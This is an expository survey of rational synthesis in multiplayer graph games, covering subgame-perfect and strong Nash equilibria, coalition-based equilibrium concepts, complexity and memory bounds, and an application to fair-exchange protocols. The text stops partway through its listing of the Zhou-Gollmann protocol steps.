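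In the first round there are no labels yet, so the other players can threaten anything. The vertices that get label 1 in this round are exactly those from which their owner can force a win, which gives the test for Nash equilibrium. Each new label rules out some threats, which can lead to more labels in the next round. Labels never return to 0, so the process stops after at most as many rounds as there are vertices. Under the final labels, a play is the outcome of an SPE exactly when every player who owns a vertex with label 1 on the play wins.

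Reaching the goal is also a parity objective in the goal game, because the token stays at the goal once it gets there. In the version where player 2 moves second, player 2's vertex on the left gets label 1 in the first round, because player 2 can move to the goal. Player 1's vertex keeps label 0, because player 2 could choose the dead end. In the second round, player 2 can no longer make this threat, because choosing the dead end would mean losing from a vertex labelled 1. Player 1's vertex therefore gets label 1 too, and going right is no longer an equilibrium outcome.

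An algorithm can solve the problem in NP by guessing the final labels, a short proof that another round would not change them, and a play that respects the labels and that the system wins. Guessing more 1s than necessary is harmless because extra 1s only exclude plays.

Brice's problem applies the equilibrium condition to all players. To model a committed controller, we can assign the system's vertices to an extra player who wins every play and so never has a reason to deviate. The system keeps its objective but has no moves. The problem therefore remains in NP.

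### Non-cooperative synthesis: two Provers and a Challenger

In the non-cooperative problem, there must be a controller such that, for every response, either the system wins or some environment player gains by deviating after some history. This condition has the same ∃∀∃ quantifier pattern as under Nash equilibrium.

Bruyère and colleagues turn the three quantifiers into three roles in a new game. Prover 1 plays the controller, Challenger proposes a response in which the system loses, and Prover 2 tries to refute that response. Together they construct one play of the original game:

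1. Challenger predicts which players will win. The prediction must be that the system loses.
2. When the token is at a vertex of the system, Prover 1 moves it.
3. When the token is at a vertex of environment player i, Challenger proposes a move. Prover 2 either accepts it or makes a different move, which counts as a deviation by player i.
4. After a deviation by player i, Challenger makes a new prediction for the subgame that has just begun. If the old prediction was that player i loses, the new one must be too. Challenger may freely change the predictions for everyone else, including the system.

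The winner depends on how often Prover 2 deviates:

- If Prover 2 deviates only finitely often, Challenger wins exactly when the last prediction is right for every player.
- If Prover 2 deviates infinitely often, but from some point on only for player i, Challenger wins unless player i wins despite a final prediction that it loses.
- If Prover 2 deviates infinitely often for two or more players, Challenger wins, because an SPE only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time.

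Prover 2 may still deviate finitely often for several different players. Sometimes it has to, because a threat may apply only after a history that the proposed response would never produce, and Prover 2 must bring the token there to test the threat.

In the original goal game, if Prover 1 plays the controller that chooses the goal on the left, the Provers win in every case, as they should, because the controller is correct. If Challenger proposes that player 1 go left, Prover 2 accepts and the system wins, contrary to Challenger's prediction. If Challenger proposes going right and predicts that player 1 loses, Prover 2 goes left instead. Player 1 then reaches the goal, but Challenger has to keep predicting a loss. If Challenger predicts that player 1 wins on the right, Prover 2 accepts and the prediction is wrong again.

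The general proof follows the same lines. Suppose σ₀ solves the problem and Prover 1 plays it. If Challenger's response is subgame-perfect, Prover 2 accepts everything, and the system wins, contrary to Challenger's prediction. If the response isn't subgame-perfect, some player i gains by deviating after some history h, so Prover 2 brings the token to the end of h. If Challenger now predicts that player i loses, Prover 2 plays the profitable deviation. If Challenger predicts that player i wins, Prover 2 accepts every proposal from then on, and player i loses.

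Conversely, if no controller solves the problem, every strategy of Prover 1 has a subgame-perfect response in which the system loses. Challenger can propose this response and correctly predict its winners in every subgame. No deviation turns a predicted loss into a win, so Challenger wins.

### Keeping the controller fixed

This argument works only if Prover 1 plays a single controller. So Prover 1 sees the token's path, but doesn't see Challenger's proposals or predictions, or whether Prover 2 accepted a move. Challenger must repeat the old prediction when there was no deviation, so that Prover 1 can't tell from the number of steps whether there was one.

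No controller solves the non-cooperative problem in the following small example. Player 1 can go left or right. If player 1 goes right, both player 1 and the system lose. If player 1 goes left, the system can choose x, where only the system wins, or y, where only player 1 wins. If the system chooses x, player 1 loses either way and may go right, so the system may lose too. If the system chooses y, player 1 goes left and the system loses.

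But suppose Prover 1 could see Challenger's proposals. If Challenger proposed left, Prover 1 could choose x, and the system would win, contrary to the prediction. If Challenger proposed right and predicted a loss for player 1, Prover 2 could go left and Prover 1 could choose y, and player 1 would win, contrary to the prediction. The Provers would win by using x in one case and y in the other even though the token followed the same path, which no single controller can do.

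### Reducing it to an ordinary game

Games with several players and limited information are undecidable in general, but in this game only Prover 1 has limited information. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for SPEs and ω-Regular Objectives*, the conference version of the same work by Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, outlines how this allows a reduction to a two-player parity game.

The first step is to add a finite-state machine that records who deviated last and whether the last two deviations were by different players. The Provers' objective can then be expressed as a Rabin objective, a standard form consisting of pairs of sets (E, F). A play satisfies the objective if, for at least one pair, it visits E only finitely often and F infinitely often.

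The next step merges the two Provers into one that sees only what Prover 1 sees. The merged Prover doesn't know what Challenger has proposed, so it chooses a table that gives a reply, accept or deviate, for every possible proposal and prediction. There are exponentially many such tables. The merger doesn't weaken Prover 2, because a player with a Rabin objective who can win can do so with a memoryless strategy. Prover 2's reply therefore only has to depend on the current state and on the part of the history that Prover 1 can also see.

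The remaining game has two players, one of whom, the Prover, has limited information. The algorithm removes this limitation by tracking the set of states the game could be in, given what the Prover has seen. A parity automaton checks that the Prover wins every play that the Prover cannot tell apart from the actual one. The result is a parity game with full information, which standard algorithms can solve.

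A winning strategy in that game translates back into a finite-memory controller. The controller needs at most exponential memory if the number of players is fixed, and at most doubly exponential memory otherwise. Some games require exponential memory.

### The cost of credibility

For parity objectives, the algorithm takes time exponential in the number of vertices and colours and doubly exponential in the number of players. This puts the non-cooperative problem in 2EXPTIME, or in EXPTIME if the number of players is fixed. The corresponding upper bounds for Nash equilibrium are EXPTIME and PSPACE. It is unclear whether the problem is harder for SPE, because Bruyère and colleagues prove only the same lower bounds as for Nash equilibrium: PSPACE-hardness in general, NP-hardness with three players and coNP-hardness with four.

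The existing proof of the PSPACE lower bound also works for subgame-perfect equilibrium because, in the game that encodes a formula with alternating quantifiers, every Nash response to the controller is also subgame-perfect.

The NP-hardness proof for three players uses a game designed to rule out non-credible threats. The reduction starts from a two-player game in which one side must satisfy two parity objectives at once. Deciding whether that side can win is coNP-hard. In the new game, the system plays the opposing side. Players 1 and 2 each have one of the two objectives, and player 2 chooses the moves of the side that must satisfy both. Players 1 and 2 also repeatedly get the chance to leave for an exit where everyone wins, including the system. If nobody leaves, the system loses.

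If the system can always make one of the two objectives fail, the player with that objective prefers to leave, so the system wins in every equilibrium. If the other side can satisfy both objectives, players 1 and 2 can do so without ever leaving, and the system loses. This profile is an SPE because players 1 and 2 go to the exit after any deviation, and both win there, so the threat is not against either player's interest. A correct controller therefore exists exactly when the other side cannot satisfy both objectives.

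For reachability objectives and a fixed number of players, the problem takes only polynomial time, as under Nash equilibrium. The merged Prover always sees the token's current vertex and is uncertain only about things like the predictions and the last deviation, which have a fixed number of combinations when the number of players is fixed. The number of moves at each vertex could also grow, but we can replace a choice among many moves with a series of two-way choices. The number of sets of possible states therefore no longer grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

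Bruyère and colleagues also say their algorithm improves the running time for LTL objectives from triply to doubly exponential. Their theorem alone doesn't imply this, because translating LTL formulas into parity objectives can make the graph doubly exponentially larger, and an algorithm that is exponential in the size of the graph then takes triply exponential time. A more careful analysis might still give the better bound, as it does for reachability.

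### History variables in Strategy Logic

Fisman and colleagues proved in 2010 that cooperative synthesis with LTL objectives is 2EXPTIME-complete for both Nash equilibrium and SPE. They first had to extend Strategy Logic, which could express Nash equilibrium but not SPE. Formulas in the original logic can't refer to histories that depart from the players' strategies, which is where non-credible threats occur.

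Fisman and colleagues therefore added variables for histories. The formula φ(z; h) states that φ holds in the play that runs through h and then follows the profile z. With y as the profile to check, the condition for SPE becomes

SPE(y) = ∀h ⋀ᵢ ∀zᵢ (φᵢ(y₋ᵢ, zᵢ; h) → φᵢ(y; h)),

where i ranges over the environment players. Apart from the history h, this is the formula for Nash equilibrium. The objectives apply to the whole play and not just to the part after h, so if h contains an unanswered request, the players' later moves still have to answer it.

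The tree automaton handles the new variable h by reading an extra label that marks the nodes along h. It follows the marked path to its end, continues as the strategies prescribe, and checks φ along the way. The quantifier ∀h is next to another universal quantifier, so it adds no quantifier alternation, and the doubly exponential bound for cooperative synthesis still holds. For non-cooperative synthesis, this method gives triply exponential time, as it does for Nash equilibrium.

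As printed, the formula is slightly too strict for synthesis. The variable h ranges over all histories, including those in which the system departs from its own controller. This makes no difference in turn-based games, because the environment has an equilibrium after those histories too. But Fisman and colleagues let players move simultaneously. Suppose the system can either let everyone win or make players 1 and 2 choose heads or tails at the same time, where player 1 wins if the choices match and player 2 if they differ. The second option has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, so the formula rejects even a controller that always takes the first. The automaton can avoid this by ignoring histories that conflict with the controller, which doesn't change the complexity.

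Bruyère and colleagues state that an encoding in Strategy Logic already shows the non-cooperative SPE problem to be decidable. This seems to conflict with the need for history variables, but they cite a later version of the logic, by Mogavero and colleagues, in which a formula can assign players new strategies partway through a play. This gives another way to describe what happens after a deviation.

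In *A Look Back at Strategy Logic*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026), who created the original logic, don't discuss this limitation. They recall wanting to express Nash equilibria and secure equilibria, a variant in which players also prefer their opponents to lose if their own result stays the same. They credit the 2010 paper with considering several variations of equilibrium, but mention neither SPE nor history variables. They still see room for a logic weaker than Strategy Logic that captures equilibria. To cover SPE, such a logic would also need some way to describe play after a deviation.

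## Strong Nash equilibrium: groups may deviate together

Subgame perfection rules out the threat in the goal game because player 2 would not carry it out. A simpler objection to that equilibrium is that players 1 and 2 both want to reach the goal, so they could just agree to go there. Neither Nash nor subgame-perfect equilibrium accounts for such agreements, because both only rule out gains from one player changing strategy alone.

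Requiring credible threats doesn't always help. Suppose three environment players vote once, simultaneously, on options A and B, and the majority decides. Players 1 and 2 want B, while player 3 and the system want A. If all three vote for A, nobody can change the result alone, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. It is also subgame-perfect, since no decisions follow the vote. But if players 1 and 2 both switch to B, they both win. Cooperative synthesis under either concept accepts the suggestion that everyone vote for A, so a designer who relies on it is assuming that players 1 and 2 won't coordinate.

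Feinstein and Kupferman mention voting, message exchange and the allocation of shared resources as applications where groups may deviate. Brenguier (2013), in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, adds that one person may control several devices on a network, such as a laptop and a phone. The model treats these devices as separate players, and Nash equilibrium guarantees nothing if they coordinate.

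*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with messages, in which Alice, Bob and Charlie each have infinitely many items to send to both of the others. Alice wants to cheat Bob by receiving more items from him than she sends. If Alice and Bob exchange items through Charlie, neither has to trust the other, but Charlie could help Alice cheat. A two-player model cannot represent this collusion.

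### Aumann's definition

Robert Aumann introduced strong Nash equilibrium (SNE) in 1959. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, restates the definition: no group of players can all get higher payoffs by changing their strategies while the other players' strategies stay the same. Aumann was interested in games that the same players repeat many times. In such games, players would tend to move away from any arrangement that some group could improve on for all its members, so a "steady state" has to withstand deviations by groups as well as individuals.

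Write σ[C ← τ] for the profile σ after the members of a group C have replaced their strategies by τ. For win-or-lose objectives, a profile σ is a 0-fixed SNE if, for every non-empty group C of environment players who lose outcome(σ) and every choice τ of new strategies for them,

at least one member of C also loses outcome(σ[C ← τ]).

As before, only losers matter. If C has one member, this is the condition for Nash equilibrium, so every SNE is a Nash equilibrium.

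Feinstein and Kupferman show how much the condition adds with a small Büchi game. The token starts at vertex a, where player 1 can move it to h, where it stays forever, or to b. Player 2 owns b and can keep the token there or move it to c. Player 1 owns c and can move the token to x or y, and from either it returns to c. The system has no choices and wants the token at h. Player 1 wants to visit x infinitely often, and player 2 wants to visit y infinitely often.

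Suppose player 1 moves to h, player 2 would stay at b, and player 1 would always choose x at c. The system wins and the other two lose. If player 1 moves to b instead, the token stays there and player 1 still loses. Player 2 can't change the outcome alone, because it never gets the token when player 1 moves to h. The profile is also subgame-perfect, because player 2 would lose at c too and so has no reason to leave b.

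But if player 1 moves to b, player 2 moves to c, and player 1 then alternates between x and y, both players win, so the profile is not an SNE. Cooperative synthesis has no solution under SNE in this game, because players 1 and 2 lose whenever the system wins and can always deviate together and win.

### Who joins, who reacts and who stays out

Every member of a deviating group must gain strictly, because otherwise some member would have no reason to take part. In the example with messages, Bob can respond to the fraud by ending all exchanges with both Alice and Charlie. Alice already has what she wanted, but Charlie has cheated nobody and has lost a partner, so a rational Charlie would refuse to help.

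This condition also excludes players who could help without losing anything. Brice and colleagues treat the communication infrastructure as a player that nobody can harm, so it may help anyone cheat. Under SNE, a player that wins whatever happens never joins a group. The definition also ignores side payments. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) discusses concepts that use a group's total or average gain rather than each member's gain, which makes sense if members can compensate one another.

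Outsiders keep their strategies when a group deviates, but they can still react, because a strategy covers every history, including those in which others have deviated. Their responses must already be part of their strategies when the game begins.

Aumann compares this with a condition on the single game that lets outsiders choose their reaction to each group. A profile is "acceptable" if, for every group, the outsiders have some way to prevent all its members from gaining at once. He had proved in 1959 that a game's acceptable payoffs are exactly the strong equilibrium payoffs of its infinite repetition, where each player receives the average over all rounds. Strategies fixed in advance for the repeated game can therefore include all the reactions that outsiders need.

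The system cannot join a deviating group because it is committed to its controller. If the designer controls several components, Feinstein and Kupferman merge them into one player, so none of them can join a group. As under Nash equilibrium, excluding the system matters only in non-cooperative synthesis. If the system could join a group of losers, some equilibria that are bad for it would no longer be stable, and the controller would not have to rule them out.

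### The deviator game

Under Nash equilibrium, all the other players can unite against a player who deviates. When groups may deviate, nobody knows which of the other players are in the group. The player who should punish the deviator may be an accomplice who has followed the agreed strategy so far. In the game above, only player 2 could punish player 1 for leaving a, but player 2 gains by letting player 1 through.

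Brenguier handles this with a two-player game, the deviator game. Eve tries to show that a profile is stable, and Adam tries to find a group that gains by leaving it. They move a token on the original graph and record the set D of players who have deviated. D is empty at the start. In a turn-based game, each step goes as follows:

1. Eve proposes a move for the owner of the current vertex.
2. Adam either makes that move or chooses a different one.
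3. If Adam chooses a different move, the owner of the vertex joins D and remains in it.

When players move simultaneously, Eve proposes an action for every player, and everyone whose action Adam changes joins D.

Eve proposes a move after every history, so her strategy amounts to a complete profile. Brenguier proves that a group can bring about a play by changing strategies exactly when it includes everyone in the final set D. We therefore don't have to consider larger groups, since the additional members would contribute nothing to the deviation and would also have to gain from it.

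Brenguier developed the game for a stricter concept, in which no member of a deviating group may gain, and for payoffs averaged over an infinite play. But the construction works for any kind of objective, and Feinstein and Kupferman adapt it to SNE by deriving a new winning condition from the definition of SNE. We guess a set W of players, including the system, who are to win in the suggested outcome.

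- If D stays empty, Eve wins if everyone in W wins the play.
- If somebody deviates, Eve wins if D contains a member of W or if at least one player in D loses the play.

A member of W has nothing to gain, so a group that includes one does not threaten the equilibrium. The same holds for a group that includes the system, because Eve wins as soon as Adam changes one of the system's moves. Cooperative synthesis has a solution under SNE exactly when Eve has a winning strategy for some W.

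In the game with vertices a, b and c, W must contain only the system, and Eve must propose h. Adam moves to b, which puts player 1 in D. If Eve proposes that player 2 stay at b, Adam moves to c and player 2 joins D. Adam then alternates between x and y whatever Eve proposes, so both players in D win and Eve loses. If she proposes c instead, Adam follows the proposal and D contains only player 1, who wins if Adam always chooses x.

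### Solving it in polynomial space

With n environment players, there are 2ⁿ possible sets D, so the deviator game can be exponentially larger than the original. An algorithm that wrote it out in full would need exponential memory. Brenguier avoids this by using the fact that players never leave D, so D can change at most n times during a play.

The algorithm processes one set D at a time, on a graph about the size of the original. When a new player deviates, the token leaves this graph. The algorithm then calls itself on the larger set to check whether Eve can still win, records the answer, and reuses the memory for the next case. At most n + 1 calls are open at once, and each needs only polynomial memory. The running time can still be exponential, because there may be exponentially many cases to check.

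For Büchi objectives, the game for a fixed D is simple. If D contains only losers of the suggested outcome, then to win without adding anyone to D, Adam must visit every member's target set infinitely often, and Eve only has to prevent this for one member. While D is empty, Adam has accepted every proposal, so Eve needs a path on which everyone in W wins and from which no deviation lets Adam win. This is the same kind of path search as under Nash equilibrium, except that there we only had to check whether one player could win against all the others.

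Feinstein and Kupferman conclude that cooperative synthesis under strong Nash equilibrium is PSPACE-complete for Büchi and co-Büchi objectives. They prove the lower bound by reducing from non-cooperative synthesis under Nash equilibrium. Their upper bound covers all Boolean combinations of conditions of the form "the play visits this set infinitely often", including parity objectives.

Under standard assumptions about complexity classes, the problem is therefore considerably harder than under Nash equilibrium, where it is solvable in polynomial time for Büchi objectives and NP-complete for co-Büchi. The difference comes from the number of possible groups. If the number of players is fixed, so is the number of sets D, and the Büchi case again takes polynomial time.

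The algorithm depends on deterministic strategies. For average payoffs, Brenguier notes that whether an equilibrium exists becomes undecidable if strategies may use both memory and randomness. This is already true for three players when only one may deviate at a time.

### Remembering a whole group

In a game with k players, including the system, an environment player who punishes a single deviator has to distinguish only k−2 possible deviators. To deter a group, the punishers have to make at least one member lose, and which member they can target may depend on the whole group. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with k.

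Feinstein and Kupferman prove that exponential memory is sometimes necessary. In their game, player 1 tries to organise a conspiracy among the other k−2 environment players. The size m of the group is fixed in advance.

1. Player 1 chooses a group A of m other environment players.
2. The members of A receive the token one after another. Each can send it to an exit, where only the system wins, or pass it on.
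3. The last member of A can pass the token to any of the k−2 players. Call this player the referee.
4. The referee names a group B of m players.
5. Player 1 picks one member of B. Everyone then wins except the system, the referee and the player picked.

The system wins only if the token reaches the exit, and then all the environment players lose. Player 1 needs the help of every member of A to avoid the exit, so the group that might deviate is A together with player 1. If the referee belongs to A, the deviation fails, because the referee always loses.

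Suppose the referee is not in A. If it names A, player 1 has to pick a member of A, who then loses. The deviation fails because one of the deviating players hasn't gained. If the referee names any other group B, then B contains somebody outside A, since both groups have m members. Player 1 picks that person, and all the deviating players win.

A suitable equilibrium therefore exists, but only if every possible referee can name exactly the group that conspired. The token is at the same vertex whichever group it was, so the referee has to remember. There are k−3 players other than the system, player 1 and the referee, so the number of groups to distinguish is

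(k−3 choose m).

With 23 players and m = 10, every referee needs at least 20 choose 10 = 184,756 memory states. Feinstein and Kupferman use a different game, the one with the road, for Nash equilibrium, and it requires only 21 states with the same number of players.

The bound is exponential in the number of players but not in the size of this graph, which has separate vertices for every group. With 23 players and m = 10, the graph has about 10.9 million vertices, far more than the number of memory states in the referee.

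But a much smaller graph can force the same amount of memory. Player 1 can go through the other players in a fixed order and decide for each whether to include it in the group. The referee can also name its group one player at a time. After each name, player 1 decides whether to pick that player, and it must pick the last one named if it has not picked anyone earlier. The vertices only need to encode the current position and the number of players chosen so far. The referee still has to remember the whole group, but fewer than 10,000 vertices are enough for 23 players.

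Exponential memory also always suffices for Büchi objectives. Feinstein and Kupferman obtain this upper bound from the deviator game, in which a player has to remember the current set D and whatever it needs to satisfy the objectives of the intended winners.

### More memory can destroy the solution

The game with vertices a, b and c has no solution under SNE, but it would have one if the environment players had to use memoryless strategies, even when they deviate. Player 1 would then have to choose x every time or y every time at c, so at most one of the two players could win there. Since they could not both gain by deviating, the profile that takes the token to h would be stable. Two memory states are enough for player 1 to alternate between x and y, and then the game has no solution.

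Aumann's 1960 paper has a similar example with graded payoffs. Player 1 can end a round with payoffs of 2 for itself and 1 for player 2, or let player 2 choose which of them gets 6 while the other gets nothing. If they repeat the game and player 2 alternates between its two choices, both receive 3 on average, which would be impossible if player 2 made the same choice every time.

Under Nash equilibrium, allowing unlimited memory instead of only memoryless strategies can't destroy a solution when the objectives are Büchi or reachability. A single deviator has only one objective to satisfy, and a player who can force such an objective can do so without memory. A deviating group has to satisfy several objectives at once, which may require memory even when each objective alone does not.

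The deviation therefore matters because it serves several objectives, which can also belong to one player. Feinstein and Kupferman give a two-player game in which the environment player wants to visit each of two vertices infinitely often. It can't do this without memory, so it may as well go where the system wins. If it has memory, it alternates between the two vertices, and the system loses. The solution also disappears under Nash equilibrium in this game, because Nash and strong Nash equilibrium are identical when there is only one environment player.

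More memory can also create solutions under both concepts, for example when player 1, rather than the system, has to alternate between their two targets.

### Would a group really coordinate?

One objection to SNE is that it assumes a degree of coordination that groups of strangers may not manage. The players in a group have to find each other, agree on a plan without alerting the others, and trust each other to carry it out. In the conspiracy game, they would also need to know which group the referee's program cannot name.

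Trust is less of a problem when players only win or lose, because all members win after a successful group deviation and none can gain by breaking the agreement. But a member may have no reason to keep it. At c, player 1 wins by alternating, as it promised player 2, but would also win by always choosing x. With graded payoffs, members may want to break the agreement, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players who have agreed to cooperate can each do better by defecting.

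In cooperative synthesis, a designer may want to be safe against coordinated deviations without believing that they are likely. If the suggested profile is an SNE, it is stable whether or not the players can communicate, since every SNE is a Nash equilibrium. Sometimes coordination is realistic. For example, someone who owns both a laptop and a phone can plan a joint deviation without negotiating with anyone, and both devices will carry it out. However, requiring an SNE may force the designer to reject a suggestion that would have worked in practice. There may also be no SNE, which is a common problem with graded payoffs.

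This argument doesn't apply to non-cooperative synthesis, where the controller must win in every equilibrium. If groups can deviate, fewer profiles are equilibria, so assuming that players coordinate makes the designer's task easier. In the file-sharing game, the simple controller grants a download whenever its rule allows. The profile in which neither player ever uploads is a Nash equilibrium but not an SNE, because both players would win if they started uploading together. The controller still fails under SNE because of a different equilibrium, in which player 1 uploads at every step and player 2 never does. This profile is an SNE because player 2 already wins and player 1 cannot win by deviating alone.

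### The non-cooperative problem

Non-cooperative synthesis under SNE appears to have no published complexity result. Feinstein and Kupferman solve only the cooperative problem, while Bruyère et al. and Brice study the non-cooperative one for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium.

For LTL objectives, the method of Fisman and colleagues at least shows that the problem is decidable. In Strategy Logic, we can write the condition for SNE as

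SNE(y) = ⋀ ∀z ⋁ (φᵢ(y) ∨ ¬φᵢ(y[C ← z])),

where the conjunction ⋀ ranges over all non-empty groups C of environment players, z over their possible new strategies, and the disjunction ⋁ over the members i of C. The condition states that, whatever a group does, some member either was already winning or still loses. Putting SNE(y) in place of Nash(y) in the formula for non-cooperative synthesis leaves its ∃∀∃ pattern unchanged, so the general theorem applies. The resulting bound is poor, because the formula has a separate part for each of the 2ⁿ−1 groups.

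Synthesis under strong Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as ordinary LTL synthesis. The same is true under Nash equilibrium, and the two equilibrium concepts coincide when there is only one environment player. A useful version should also require that at least one equilibrium exist, as Kupferman and Shenwald do.

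## Other ways to count group deviations

A group's deviation counts against a strong Nash equilibrium (SNE) only if every member gains while the outsiders keep their strategies. Other definitions change parts of this condition, usually to account for the possibility that the group breaks up, that outsiders react, or that a group does damage even though some of its members gain nothing.

A game with one decision shows several of the differences. Player 1 moves the token to x or y, where it stays. Player 1 wins at both, the system wins only at x, and player 2 wins only at y. The suggestion that player 1 choose x is an SNE, because player 2 is the only loser and has no moves. But player 1 could choose y instead and still win, which would make player 2 win and the system lose.

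### Agreements that members would break

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced coalition-proof equilibrium in 1987, which does not count a group's deviation if members of the group would then break it. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) informally describes it as a concept for players who can talk freely before the game but can't make binding agreements.

The definition of coalition-proof equilibrium builds up from single players to larger groups, always holding the strategies of players outside the group fixed. For a single player, a strategy is coalition-proof if it is a best reply. For a larger group, an agreement is self-enforcing if each smaller group's part of it is coalition-proof for that smaller group. The agreement is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing agreement is strictly better for every member. A coalition-proof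 equilibrium is a coalition-proof agreement among all the players, or among all the environment players once the controller is fixed.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how coalition-proof equilibrium differs from SNE. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Mutual defection is not an SNE, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. It is coalition-proof, though, because each player would then defect from the new agreement.

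With win-or-lose objectives, SNE and coalition-proof equilibrium are identical. If a group has a deviation that keeps a profile from being an SNE, all its members win after deviating, so no smaller group within it can gain by deviating again. The deviation is therefore self-enforcing, and the profile is not coalition-proof. Conversely, an SNE is coalition-proof because no group has a deviation from which all its members gain. Feinstein and Kupferman's PSPACE-completeness result for cooperative synthesis with Büchi and co-Büchi objectives therefore also holds for coalition-proof equilibrium.

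### Outsiders who may react

Gutierrez and colleagues assume that players can make binding agreements. In that setting, they find it implausible that the other players would keep their strategies when a group deviates. They therefore adapt the core from cooperative game theory. A profile is in the core if no group of losing players has a joint strategy that guarantees all its members win, whatever the other players do.

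Under SNE, outsiders can react to a deviation only as their strategies already prescribe, whereas under the core their reaction may depend on which group deviates and what it plans to do. Every SNE is in the core, since a deviation that succeeds against all reactions also succeeds against the prescribed one.

The core can also contain profiles that aren't Nash equilibria. In an example from the same paper, two players simultaneously choose a or b. If player 1 chooses b, both lose. If both choose a, player 1 wins. If player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b, player 2 wins. The profile where both choose a is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 could win by switching to b. But it is in the core, because player 2 can't be sure of winning when player 1 might choose b.

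Player 1 would lose by doing that, so the core also allows a kind of non-credible threat. Gutierrez and colleagues address this with the strong core, which counts only reactions that keep every original winner winning. Player 1 has no such reaction here, so the strong core excludes the profile.

Whether a profile belongs to the core depends only on who wins. A profile is in the core if no group of losers can force all its objectives against everyone else, and checking this for one group is a question about a two-player game. The core is also never empty. To find a profile in it, we can start with any profile and, whenever some group of losers can guarantee that all its members win, switch them to strategies that do so. Those members then win whatever the others do, so each round adds at least one guaranteed winner, and the process stops after at most as many rounds as there are players. Gutierrez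 and colleagues prove that the strong core is non-empty with two or three players.

With LTL objectives and at least two players, it is 2EXPTIME-complete to decide whether some profile in the core satisfies a given LTL formula, and also to decide whether all of them do. For the strong core, Gutierrez and colleagues prove only a triply exponential upper bound, because their formula quantifies existentially over profiles, then universally over deviations, and then existentially over credible reactions.

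These are verification problems with no controller, and the stability condition applies to every player. The first is close to cooperative synthesis if the system is one of the players and the formula is its objective. However, the system could then react differently to each group, whereas a designer has to fix the controller before any group forms.

### Partial gains and faulty players

Brenguier combines two conditions, each with a limit on the size of the group:

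- A profile is **k-resilient** if no group of up to k players can deviate so that even one member gains.
- A profile is **t-immune** if no group of up to t players can deviate so that an outsider does worse.

A (k, t)-robust equilibrium satisfies both conditions. Nash equilibrium is the special case k = 1 and t = 0. With graded payoffs, Brenguier also allows a tolerance r, the most that outsiders may lose.

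Immunity answers a complaint about punishment: a single faulty device could provoke punishments that block a whole protocol.

In the game with x and y, the suggestion to choose x is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient, because players 1 and 2 can deviate as a group, and player 2 gains if player 1 goes to y. It is also not 1-immune, because player 1 alone can hurt the system.

Feinstein and Kupferman use a weaker form of resilience, in which a gain counts only if the deviation harms no other member of the group. If player 1 instead loses at y in our example, x is still not 2-resilient under Brenguier's definition, but it is under the weaker one, because player 2's gain at y comes with harm to player 1.

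If the system counts among the outsiders and wins in the suggested outcome, varying the immunity bound t gives a range of problems between rational and ordinary synthesis. When t = 0, the system has no protection against faults. When t is the number of environment players, the controller must win whatever they all do, as in ordinary synthesis against a hostile environment.

A profile of dominant strategies in a game with k players is not quite the same as a (0, k−1)-robust equilibrium, although Kupferman and colleagues state that it is. A player with no choices trivially has a dominant strategy, but the other players may still be able to make it lose, which immunity forbids.

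Brenguier illustrates robustness with a file server that has two slots for connected clients. The designer must decide whether a client already in the first slot may also take the second, and whether the server handles the second slot only when the first is empty. If the server does wait for the first slot to empty, a client can reconnect as soon as its connection closes, return to the first slot and never wait. Every client can do this, so no profile is even 1-resilient. If the server handles both slots in turn but doesn't check addresses, a client can open a second connection and overwrite its rival's. The most promising design checks addresses and handles both slots.

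For average payoffs and deterministic strategies, Brenguier proves that deciding whether a robust equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete. For randomized memoryless strategies, the problem is in EXPSPACE. For LTL objectives, Kupferman and colleagues state that cooperative and non-cooperative synthesis with resilient or immune equilibria are 2EXPTIME-complete. Their upper bound for the non-cooperative case relies on the same quantifier miscount as their bound for Nash equilibrium, so the argument supports only a triply exponential time bound.

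### Attackers who won't harm themselves

Immunity protects against players who harm others no matter how much they harm themselves. Brice and colleagues assume instead that attackers are malicious but rational, meaning that they will harm others if they can do so without harming themselves. A profile is a strong secure equilibrium (SSE) if no group can deviate in a way that makes some outsider worse off without making any member worse off.

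In the original game with x and y, choosing x is not an SSE, because player 1 can hurt the system without making itself worse off. If player 1 instead loses at y, choosing x is an SSE, but it is still not 1-immune.

Brice and colleagues present SSE as a combination of strong and secure equilibrium, but it ignores deviations that help some players and harm none. Suppose player 1 can choose a goal where everyone wins or a dead end where everyone loses. Choosing the dead end is an SSE because switching to the goal harms nobody, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because player 1 would gain by switching. This problem does not arise when everyone already wins, as in the application they designed SSE for.

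That application is fair exchange. An exchange protocol is fair if, whenever at least one participant is honest, either everyone receives what they were promised or nobody receives anything. The usual definition requires this in every possible execution, even those in which attackers hurt themselves, and protocols usually need a trusted third party to satisfy it.

Brice and colleagues specify when each agent counts as wronged, for example when it has sent its item and never receives one in return. They define a protocol as a set of profiles because real protocols leave agents some freedom, as in "wait between 1 and 7 time units before sending". An attack is a group deviation that wrongs at least one agent outside the group and none inside it, and a protocol is safe if it admits no attack.

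They then let each agent win exactly when it is not wronged, and prove that a protocol is safe if and only if every profile in it is an SSE in which everyone wins. In a safe protocol, everyone wins if everyone complies, since if anyone were wronged, the empty group would count as an attacker. A deviation that breaks the SSE is the same as an attack, since in both, all the deviating agents still win and some outsider loses.

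The communication network, which is also a player, may help any attacker by delaying messages. Brice and colleagues make the network lose and everyone else win if a message never arrives. Withholding a message forever therefore harms no other player and can't be part of an attack.

They apply the model to the Zhou-Gollmann protocol, with which Alice sends Bob a message and both obtain proof of the exchange:

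1. Alice sends the encrypted message with a signed proof of origin.
2. Bob returns a signed receipt.
3. Alice sends the key, also signed.
4. Bob returns a signed receipt for the key.

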